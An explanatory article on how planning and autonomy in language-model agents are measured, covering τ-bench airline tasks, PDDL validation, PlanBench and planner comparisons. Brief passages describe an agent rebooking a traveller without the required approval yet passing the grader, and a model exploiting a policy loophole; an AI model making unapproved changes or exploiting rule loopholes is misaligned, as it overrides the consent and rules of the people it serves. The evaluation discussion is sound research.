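# Measuring and reporting autonomous planning in language-model agents

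## What is being measured when an agent is said to plan on its own?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools over several steps to pursue a goal. For example, it may look up a record, act on what it finds, read the result and continue from there. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists agents for programming, research, computer use and conversation among the kinds already in large-scale use. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set method for scoring each attempt. People draw conclusions from the scores that go well beyond the tasks, namely that agents can plan and that they can do a job unsupervised.

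Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two current definitions: OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording makes independence part of the definition, so an agent would count as autonomous before anyone had tested it. The traditional definition, an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it, is too broad because, as the newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out, it would include a thermostat. Defining an agent as a model plus the software that lets it act leaves both planning and autonomy to be tested.

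### One task, from request to score

A traveller with a basic economy ticket asks an agent at the airline's service desk for a later flight on the same route. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes 50 airline tasks of this general sort and a larger set about a shop.

The agent consists of a model, which produces the next message or tool call, and a scaffold, which is the software around the model. The scaffold supplies the prompt (which includes the airline's rules), the tools and the memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts, receives an observation and acts again. As Anthropic notes, testing an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together.

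An agent's environment is whatever it acts on. In the airline tasks, this is a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, along with a customer played by a second language model, which follows an instruction that the agent cannot read. Six of the agent's tools change the database, for instance by booking or cancelling. The other seven look things up, calculate, or transfer the customer to a human.

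The rules make the request difficult to handle. Nobody may change the flights on a basic economy ticket. A traveller may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking it, but after that a basic economy ticket is refundable only if the airline cancelled the flight or the traveller's insurance covers the reason. The agent must also list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

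A run is one attempt by the agent at the task. In a good run, the agent might ask who the customer is, look up the reservation, and find that it is basic economy and a few hours old. It might then explain that it cannot change the flight, offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and do so once the customer agrees. The trajectory is the full record of these actions and observations.

The grader then determines whether the run succeeded. A grader can be a test, a program, a model or a person; for these tasks it is a program that compares the final database with the one the task's designers expected and checks that the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed. The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but in Anthropic's account of this example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

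Another program, the evaluation harness, starts the tasks, runs the agent, keeps the records and collects the scores. Because the agent and the simulated customer word things differently each time, testers run every task more than once. If *c* out of *n* runs at a task succeed, its success rate is *c/n*, and the benchmark's main score is the average of these rates over all tasks. Later benchmarks for conversational agents keep much the same layout, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes. A domain such as air travel fixes the tools, the database and the rules, and each task adds a customer's story, a starting database and the expected behaviour.

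### Planning, stated formally

Computer scientists have studied planning since the 1960s and have an exact definition of its simplest form, classical planning. In the version that Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give in their plea for stricter research on planning with language models, a problem has six parts:

- a finite set of states *S*, where a state fixes everything relevant (which flight the traveller is on, in which cabin, how old the booking is);
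- a start state *s₀*, here a basic economy seat on the morning flight;
- a set of goal states *G*, here every state in which the traveller has a seat on the evening flight and none on the morning one;
- a set of actions *A*, each with conditions that settle in which states it is applicable;
- a transition function *f*, which gives the state that results from an action, so that *f(a, s) = s′*;
- a cost *c(a, s)*, zero or more, for taking action *a* in state *s*.

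A plan *a₁, …, aₙ* solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state where it is taken and the last one leads to a goal state. That is, *f(a₁, s₀) = s₁*, *f(a₂, s₁) = s₂* and so on, with *sₙ* in *G*. Researchers usually write such problems in a standard language, PDDL, so that a program called a validator can check a proposed plan.

In the traveller's case, the one-step plan "change the flights" fails because basic economy flights can't be changed. "Cancel, then book" works while the booking is less than a day old. Read literally, the rules also allow the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights, since any traveller may move to a higher cabin by paying the difference and only basic economy flights are fixed. The same two actions in the opposite order fail at the first step. The upgrade makes the change possible but doesn't itself bring the traveller any closer to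 the evening flight, so an agent that picks whichever action looks most like progress would miss this route.

The two routes also differ in price. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) distinguishes the shortest solution, which has the fewest actions, from the optimal one, which has the lowest cost. Both routes take two actions, not counting messages and look-ups. If rebooking costs the traveller $60 and the upgrade route costs $140, only rebooking is optimal. If the ticket is three days old and uninsured, rebooking is no longer a valid plan, and only the upgrade route is left.

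The agent has to work out most of these conditions from the written rules, since the tools do not enforce all of them. If the agent calls the flight-change tool on a basic economy ticket, the software will make the change even though the airline forbids it. A plan that is valid given the actions the software allows may therefore be invalid given the actions the airline allows.

Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the start state and what each action will do. Neither assumption holds at the service desk. The agent can see the database only through its tools, and it learns the customer's wishes a sentence at a time. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) restates the τ-bench tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for planning with hidden states and uncertain outcomes. The hidden state includes both the database and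 the customer. A tool call has a fixed effect on the database, but the customer may reply to a message in several ways.

Under these conditions a fixed list of actions is seldom enough, so the solution becomes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In the general case, according to *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), the policy assigns an action to each belief state, meaning each set of probabilities the agent might assign to the possible states of the world. "Look up the booking; if it is less than a day old, offer to cancel; if not, price an upgrade" is a small policy. Its first action changes nothing in the world and is useful only for the information it provides. Such an action would have no use in a classical problem, where the planner knows everything at the start.

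Offline planning works out a policy for every possible belief, which is infeasible in large problems. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) contrasts this with online planning, in which the planner looks for a good course of action from its present belief only, acts, observes and plans again. A scaffold's loop fits the online pattern, so the record may contain no complete plan to inspect. The trajectory contains the actions the agent took, but the same actions could come from looking ahead at every step or from following a familiar routine.

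Replanning matters more when the state can change without the agent acting. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists the assumption that only the planner's actions change the state among the simplifications of classical planning. This assumption holds for the τ-bench database, but at a real airline, somebody else may buy the last evening seat while the customer is deciding.

### Ability and autonomy

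Autonomy is what an agent does without human help or approval. It is easy to confuse with ability, partly because developers tend to increase both at once. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as the designer's decision about how far the agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They grade it by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level of autonomy to observer at the highest.

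The airline's rules show that an agent's autonomy can change while its capability stays the same. Because the agent must obtain a "yes" before each change, the customer approves everything important. Removing that rule would make the agent more autonomous, with the same model, tools and skill at finding a route to the evening flight. An agent can also be highly autonomous but able to do very little. Feng and colleagues describe one that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations that deploy agents, recommending that an assessment of what an agent can do should inform but not settle how much it may do alone.

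Help is also different from approval. The customer at the service desk gives the agent both facts (a name, a preferred time) and consent, and the human colleague who takes over a hopeless case also helps. In τ-bench a language model plays the customer, so no person takes part in a run, but the agent's role is still supervised because it waits for permission at every important step. A benchmark of this design measures ability at one fixed setting of autonomy, and the success rate doesn't show how the agent would behave at another.

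### From score to claim

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs on the airline tasks, and its developer announces that it can plan and can staff a service desk by itself. Five claims lie along the way:

1. The agent passed these graders.
2. It solved these tasks.
3. It would solve other tasks of this kind.
4. It did so by planning.
5. It could do such work unsupervised.

The first claim is a matter of record, but each of the others needs an assumption that the score does not establish. Specialists in educational testing have dealt with this problem for decades, and many hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies that view to machine learning. It recommends stating the inference you want to draw, listing the conditions under which it would hold, and narrowing it to what the evidence supports.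 On this view, it makes little sense to call τ-bench valid or invalid, because its scores may be good evidence for the second claim and nearly useless for the fifth.

Treating every pass as a solved task assumes outcome validity. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this term to mean that a grader reports success if, and only if, the agent solved the task. In practice, a grader can pass a bad run or fail a good one. An agent that rebooks the traveller without asking first breaks a rule, but it passes because it leaves the database in the expected state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. A good run can also fail. If the designers expected a cancellation, an agent that instead upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight will fail, even though the traveller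 is on the right plane. Anthropic reports a similar case on τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the task as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer.

The third claim is about tasks that nobody has run. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that its designers might have used, so the sample has to represent that set. Fifty tasks written around one invented airline represent some kinds of customer service much better than others. The successes must also come from something that the agent will carry over to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues define task validity as a task being solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test. A task is invalid in this sense if the database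 lists only one evening flight, because an agent that cannot compare flights will still choose correctly, or if the payment tool is broken, because even an agent that has the ability will fail.

Whether a test result shows planning depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. That depends largely on what "planning" means. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, who work on automated planning, describe it as choosing and organising actions for a purpose, and add that this requires predicting what the actions will do. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) defines it more loosely, as breaking a problem into smaller subtasks with a path through them. An agent could meet the second definition by following a remembered template, without predicting what its actions will do.

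The main rival explanation for a good score, long familiar in the field, is that the agent follows ready-made rules instead of planning. Lassiter and Bent contrast deliberative agents, which reason over an internal representation of their environment, with reactive ones, which apply rules linking a condition to an action. "If the ticket is basic economy and the customer wants another flight, offer to cancel and rebook" is such a rule, and an agent equipped with it would pass many airline tasks without looking ahead. This might not matter to the airline, but the difference would probably show if the rules changed. If the cancellation period shrank to an hour, for example, the reactive agent would keep making the same offer, while an agent that works out consequences could look for the upgrade route. Low scores are also ambiguous. Katz and colleagues warn that one figure can mix the parsing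 of language, tool use, retrieval, formatting and planning, so an agent may find the right plan and fail because it misread a date.

To make the last claim, one must assume that the test conditions resemble unattended work in every way that matters, including who the customers are, the consequences of a mistake and whether anybody would notice it. Developers often try to support this assumption with a second study, but that may not help. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that two well-supported steps do not automatically make a supported chain, because the second study may concern a different system, population, outcome or period. Reynolds quotes the measurement theorist Kane, who wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that one must first establish that the links connect. For example, an airline might have a sound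 benchmark score for the agent and an equally sound trial in which staff checked every booking before it went through. The airline still could not work out from these results how many wrong bookings to expect when no one is checking.

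## How is planning tested when a plan can be checked exactly?

In the airline service-desk task, a grader could fail a good plan because the task's designers had expected a different one. Classical planning removes that risk. Its tasks define the states, actions and goal formally, so a program can check any proposed plan, including one that nobody thought of. Researchers have tested language models on such tasks since 2022, and scores have risen from close to zero to roughly match those of specialised planning software. People still disagree about what this shows, mostly because of the choice of tasks, the names used in them and the software that the models are compared with.

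### A task, a plan and a validator

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) was created in 1998 for the new International Planning Competition, which needed a common notation for software that had used several. Katz and colleagues explain that PDDL divides a problem into two files. The domain file defines the predicates (properties and relations, such as one block being on another) and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

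Blocksworld, the best-known domain, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks, describe its four actions: "pick-up" and "put-down" take a block from the table and return it there, while "unstack" and "stack" do the same with another block in place of the table. Suppose that A stands on B, C is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. The core of the problem file is:

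```
(:objects A B C)
(:init (on A B) (ontable B) (ontable C)
       (clear A) (clear C) (handempty))
(:goal (on B A))
```

Any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, so B is not clear. The domain file defines "unstack" like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
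               (not (handempty))))
```

To take x off y, x must be on y with nothing on top of it, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, y is clear, and none of the three preconditions holds any longer. Four actions solve the task:

| Step | Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack A from B | A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds A, B is clear |
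| 2 | put down A | the hand holds A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| 3 | pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds B |
| 4 | stack B on A | the hand holds B, A is clear | B is on A |

A validator checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final state with the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) notes that VAL, the usual validator, also reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions. Given the plan "pick up B, stack B on A", VAL would stop at the first action because A is still on top of B, even though the plan reads well and its last step is right.

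VAL doesn't need a reference plan. The plan "unstack A from B, stack A on C, pick up B, stack B on A" also reaches the goal in four actions, because the goal doesn't specify where A should stand. A grader that compared the plan's text with a reference plan might reject it, but VAL accepts it.

The check doesn't depend on what the names mean either. Here is the same problem after someone has replaced every name with a random string:

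```
(:objects n4 k9 w2)
(:init (teb n4 k9) (lur k9) (lur w2)
       (sim n4) (sim w2) (quab))
(:goal (teb k9 n4))
```

If the actions are renamed "vorl", "fend", "mirt" and "hesk", the first plan becomes (vorl n4 k9), (fend n4), (mirt k9), (hesk k9 n4). The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use what it has read about hands and towers.

### Any plan or the cheapest plan

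In satisficing planning, any valid plan is acceptable, though plans with a lower total action cost are better. Cost-optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest possible total cost, which is a shortest plan when all actions cost the same. If the hand picks up C and puts it down again before the four steps above, the resulting six-action plan is valid but not optimal.

Finding any valid plan can be much easier than finding the shortest one. Any Blocksworld task can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This requires no search, and the work grows only moderately with the number of blocks. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking that a plan is valid is quick, but confirming that it is optimal requires showing that no better plan exists, which in general is as hard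 as planning itself.

Planning researchers describe a planner by its guarantees. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever there is one. A language model gives neither guarantee. Adding a validator makes the combination sound, because it discards invalid plans, but does nothing for completeness. (If the system may keep trying until the validator accepts something, the score also depends on how many tries it gets.)

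The usual score is coverage, the number of tasks for which a system found a valid plan. The six-action plan gets full credit under coverage. The competition scores satisficing planners by *c\*/c*, the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the submitted plan, so the six-action plan would get 4/6, or about 0.67. Katz and colleagues consider coverage better suited to optimal planning, where all accepted plans are equally good.

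### "LLMs can't plan"

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues applied this method to language models in a series of papers from 2022 to 2024, beginning with *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Li and colleagues describe eight kinds of test in the group's benchmark, PlanBench, including generating a plan, finding an optimal one, verifying a plan, predicting the result of actions and replanning. The first version used 600 Blocksworld tasks and 285 from Logistics, in which trucks and planes move packages. Some versions replaced the names in the tasks with misleading words.

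According to the summary by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially after the renaming. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made the plans worse, whereas feedback from a sound external verifier helped. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving approximate matches to text they had seen. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can propose plans for external verifiers to check.

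These tasks were small. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Some current models score close to the maximum on the benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 97 and 99 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench sets, including two with disguised names. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 7 and 49 per cent on the same sets. Little can be concluded from that gap, because a third model, GPT-5-mini, graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the success rate on each set varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, whereas VAL would have given the same result each time.

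### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper that drew newspaper coverage, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that can be made as large as needed: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and a version of Blocksworld. Simulators checked every move. For each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

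*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, found that the study had mistakenly included River Crossing puzzles with no solution and scored every answer to them as a failure. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat has three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

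Lawsen's other main objection was that some solutions are too long for the models to write out. A tower of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before this, but argued that they tend to cut long lists short. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. This is weak evidence of planning, since the program is a textbook exercise that the models have probably seen many times.

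In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They kept their conclusion, and two results give it some support. On an eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, far too early for the token limit to be the cause. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

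Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. They asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time, which removed the length problem, but the model still failed at around eight disks. It did well on solvable River Crossing tasks, even with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs but a three-seat boat. Large puzzles with four seats have many solutions, while five pairs with three seats have very few, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

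The episode showed that exact grading doesn't guarantee a sound test. The simulators checked every move correctly, but some of the tasks had no solution, and finding those tasks takes a separate check. The Hanoi results also measure something narrower than planning, because a known rule gives the next move at every point. A solver has to be accurate over hundreds of steps but doesn't have to search.

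### New tasks, with planners as the yardstick

Corrêa and colleagues, who work on automated planning, compared language models with the best software in their field. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include operating an elevator, coordinating teams of planetary rovers, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Some tasks are very large, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

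Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The three classical planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and the winners of two tracks of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The models then tried the same tasks again with every name replaced by a random string. Coverage out of 360 was:

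| System | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans for new classical problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the comparison, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

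Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Each did better in four of the eight. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 of the rover tasks to the planner's 31. Without the sandwich domain, the planner would have led by 211 to 201. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, the model's written reasoning often followed the ready-made strategy of putting everything on the table and rebuilding. Carrying that out with hundreds of blocks takes careful bookkeeping but little of the looking ahead that distinguishes planning from following a rule.

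Language models also need far more computing resources than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, and they consider this difference decisive for practical use.

Their comparison covers satisficing planning only. They say that classical planners keep a clear advantage when the plan has to be a shortest one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, dispute this for one family of tasks. The team, at Google DeepMind, built Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan, so that nobody has to prove optimality case by case. Every block that covers a goal block costs two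 actions to remove, and every goal block except the lowest costs two more to put in place:

*C* = 2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

For three goal blocks with four, two and no blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 12 + 4 = 16 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, and also did so when the problem was presented as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks, but the planners had only 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The detailed results are more modest than the "near-perfect precision" described in the abstract. In the series with growing numbers of goal blocks, the model solved about 58 per cent of the tasks and found a shortest plan for 21 per cent. When two goal blocks shared a tower, it found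 a shortest plan for 10 per cent, and its valid plans were 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The study therefore shows that a model can sometimes find shortest plans for very large problems with a simple structure, but not that it can do so reliably.

### What the names contribute

A model's score may drop after renaming because the model had relied on familiar words, or because the new text is harder to read. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separates the difficulty of a problem's structure from the difficulty of its vocabulary.

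To estimate structural difficulty, they use *h*add, an old heuristic from planning research. It assumes that actions never make anything false, and adds up the number of actions needed to reach each condition. In the three-block task, it estimates one action to clear B, two to hold B, and three to stack B on A. The shortest plan actually takes four. The estimate omits putting A down because it treats the hand as still empty after picking A up. Across three test domains, the estimates ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans with an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.66 for counting the objects.

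To measure the effect of vocabulary, Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld tasks, with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the actions and predicates renamed. The tasks' structure and shortest plans stayed the same. The model's rate of valid plans went from 67.5 per cent with the original names to 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and finally 40 per cent. With only 40 tasks, the small differences between levels mean little, but the overall fall of 27.5 points can only come from the names. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions. The size of the effect may not carry over to newer systems, because Qwen 2.5-72B is an older model and the researchers capped its output at 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 tasks to a complete renaming.

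*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tested models that write a program to solve *PDDL* tasks, and found that they sometimes did as well or better with meaningless symbols in place of the original names.

Katz and colleagues doubt that scrambled names make a fair test. Planning researchers used such "mystery domains" to keep people from tailoring their software to a known problem, and symbolic planners are unaffected by what the names mean. For a language model, uninformative or misleading names may add ambiguity unrelated to planning. Corrêa and colleagues, however, use scrambling to test whether a model reasons about the formal structure of a task.

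Both positions make sense because a high score on scrambled tasks is easier to interpret than a low one. A high score is good evidence of planning, since the model cannot have relied on the meaning of the words. A low score might come from weak planning, trouble keeping track of odd strings, or running out of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. PlanBench's low scores are even harder to interpret, because it uses misleading words, which are a harsher treatment than random strings.

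Scrambling also doesn't completely hide a familiar problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, but it never named the other four. If recognition explained its success, the model should have done much worse on those four after scrambling. Instead, coverage fell by 7 in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the domains it never named and from 104 to 97 in those it recognised. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against recognition as the explanation, because a model could use a resemblance without mentioning it.

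### Tasks that have no plan

Coverage doesn't measure the useful ability to recognize that a goal is impossible. Suppose the three-block task required A on B and B on A at once. Three blocks and a hand allow only 22 states, so a planner can check them all and prove that none meets the goal. A language model can still write a plan, which the validator will reject, but that rejection alone doesn't show that the task is impossible.

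In the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 10 of 50 tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). When writing out plans, they succeeded mostly on a single task, in which a robot can never pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared the task impossible only once. The researchers deliberately chose models without built-in long reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, so the results apply to an older generation of models.

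Newer models can do far better. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), also from October, sets constrained planning tasks in Bangla, 25.6 per cent of which are infeasible. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.7 per cent of all tasks exactly right. Even if every mistake had been on an infeasible task, it would still have recognised about 95 per cent of the infeasible tasks.

The same benchmark shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A program that always answered "infeasible" would score 25.6 per cent, and seven of the eleven model configurations scored lower. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning switched off scored 30.9 per cent, and more than half of that came from correct "infeasible" answers. It gave this answer to 46.9 per cent of all tasks. These figures imply that it identified roughly 64 per cent of the impossible tasks but also labelled about 41 per cent of the solvable ones infeasible.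 With reasoning switched on, the same model scored 80.3 per cent.

Training can also improve detection of unsolvable problems. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems detected 87.5 per cent of the unsolvable ones, more than much larger models did.

Whether a model recognizes that a task is impossible also depends on why it is impossible. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), models were much better at spotting an open contradiction in their instructions than at noticing missing information, which they tended to invent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the testers had removed a tool that the task needed. Missing information is probably the more common problem in practice, since customers often leave out details such as a date but rarely ask for two contradictory things in one sentence.

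### Rules for a sound test

Katz and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper because they saw newcomers repeating mistakes that planning researchers had learned to avoid decades earlier. Their advice amounts to four main rules about tasks, splits, grading and comparisons.

Testing on newly generated tasks reduces the risk that a model has already seen the answers. Some well-known tests, such as the Game of 24 and Mini Crosswords, take their problems from websites that also publish the answers, and there is evidence that leading models have memorised PDDL domains. Free generators exist for more than 60 domains, so testers can produce problems that nobody has seen.

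When a model trains on some tasks and is tested on others, testers should separate the tasks by number of objects or length of plan, and check that the test tasks really are harder. A random split can put the same problem in both sets with only the names changed, such as when blocks A, B and C become D, E and F. Katz and colleagues point out that a test set with 7 to 20 blocks may be no harder than a training set with 3 to 7 if plans stop at ten steps, because a plan that short can move no more than five blocks.

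The validator should be independent of the code that solves the task. A check built into that code may never verify that the plan uses only permitted actions. Language models are unreliable both as graders and as translators of test material. For example, an early version of one benchmark translated the action "get-pop", which means fetching a soda, as "get population of an object".

Testers should compare systems that offer the same guarantees. A planner that must return an optimal plan spends most of its effort proving that no better one exists, so it will look slow and weak next to a system that may return any valid plan. Testers should also give each system the same time, memory and hardware, and report the number of model calls, retries and repairs.

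Corrêa and colleagues follow most of this advice. They use new tasks, grade plans with VAL, and compare three planners that all solve the satisficing problem. However, they measure coverage even though plan quality can vary, and they could not use equal hardware. Bohnet and colleagues compare their model, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans, with a planner that does.

Under the rules, results should also show where a system fails. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that 89 per cent of failed written plans contained an inapplicable action, while few of the executable plans missed the goal. This suggests that the models had trouble tracking the state of the world. ACPBench-Hard, the test set used in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), covers the parts of planning separately, with 130 questions for each of eight skills. These skills include identifying which actions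 are applicable, predicting what state an action leads to and judging whether a given state is reachable.

### Two objections

Some researchers reply that planning with language models is a different problem, because real requests are vague, goals shift, and the agent isn't given a list of actions and their effects. On this view, requiring a strictly valid plan might penalise a useful system. Katz and colleagues accept this for tasks where nobody can say what a correct answer would be, but they argue that such tasks don't count as planning until someone has made them precise. They advise testers to find a well-defined version of the problem.

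At the service desk, that answer works for about half of the job. The flights, fares and rules translate easily into states and actions, and a validator could check any rebooking. Finding out what the customer wants and turning a written policy into preconditions are harder to formalize, and a PDDL test gives the language model both the goal and the preconditions. The objection therefore limits what a good PDDL score can show. The score is evidence that a language model can plan with a given model of the world, but little evidence that it can construct one. The objection doesn't justify trusting looser tests, because without a standard of correctness nobody can tell a good open-ended plan from a plausible one.

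The second objection is that contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, is unavoidable because models train on much of the public internet. On this view, testers should stop trying to keep benchmarks clean and move to harder, more realistic tasks. Katz and colleagues agree that tests should withstand memorisation, but they warn that harder tasks are often graded less precisely. They prefer freshly generated problems that a validator can still check.

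How well these tests measure planning depends on what the model has seen before. New instances prevent it from relying on memorised answers, but it may still recognise the domain, which scrambling only partly conceals, or use a general strategy such as unstacking everything first. The best remedy for both is a domain that did not exist when the model was trained. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues invented two, one about distributing load among servers and one about assigning hospital beds, and found them no harder overall than the three classical domains. Familiarity with the old domains therefore seems to have mattered little for the models they tested. Contamination may be unavoidable in general, but testers can measure and reduce its effect on a planning score, which is harder to do with a fixed set of realistic tasks.

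### Planning in ordinary language

Tests in natural language include some of what PDDL leaves out. Li and colleagues describe TravelPlanner as having 1,225 requests for itineraries, for which the agent must use six search tools to gather flights, hotels, restaurants and distances from about four million entries. In Natural Plan, the model is given the necessary data and must plan trips, arrange meetings or find a time that is free in several calendars. Both tests include constraints that people face in practice, such as budgets and opening hours.

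La Malfa and colleagues argue that the Natural Plan tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that fit together, than to planning a sequence of actions that change the world. They also found faults in the benchmark's reference answers. Some calendar problems have several correct solutions but only one accepted answer. In trip planning, the reference answers count a travel day as a day spent in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure and lose marks for it. On these trips, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 5 per cent. That gap can't be taken as a difference in planning ability until someone regrades the trip plans under a stated rule for travel days.

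## Does finishing a long task show that the agent planned?

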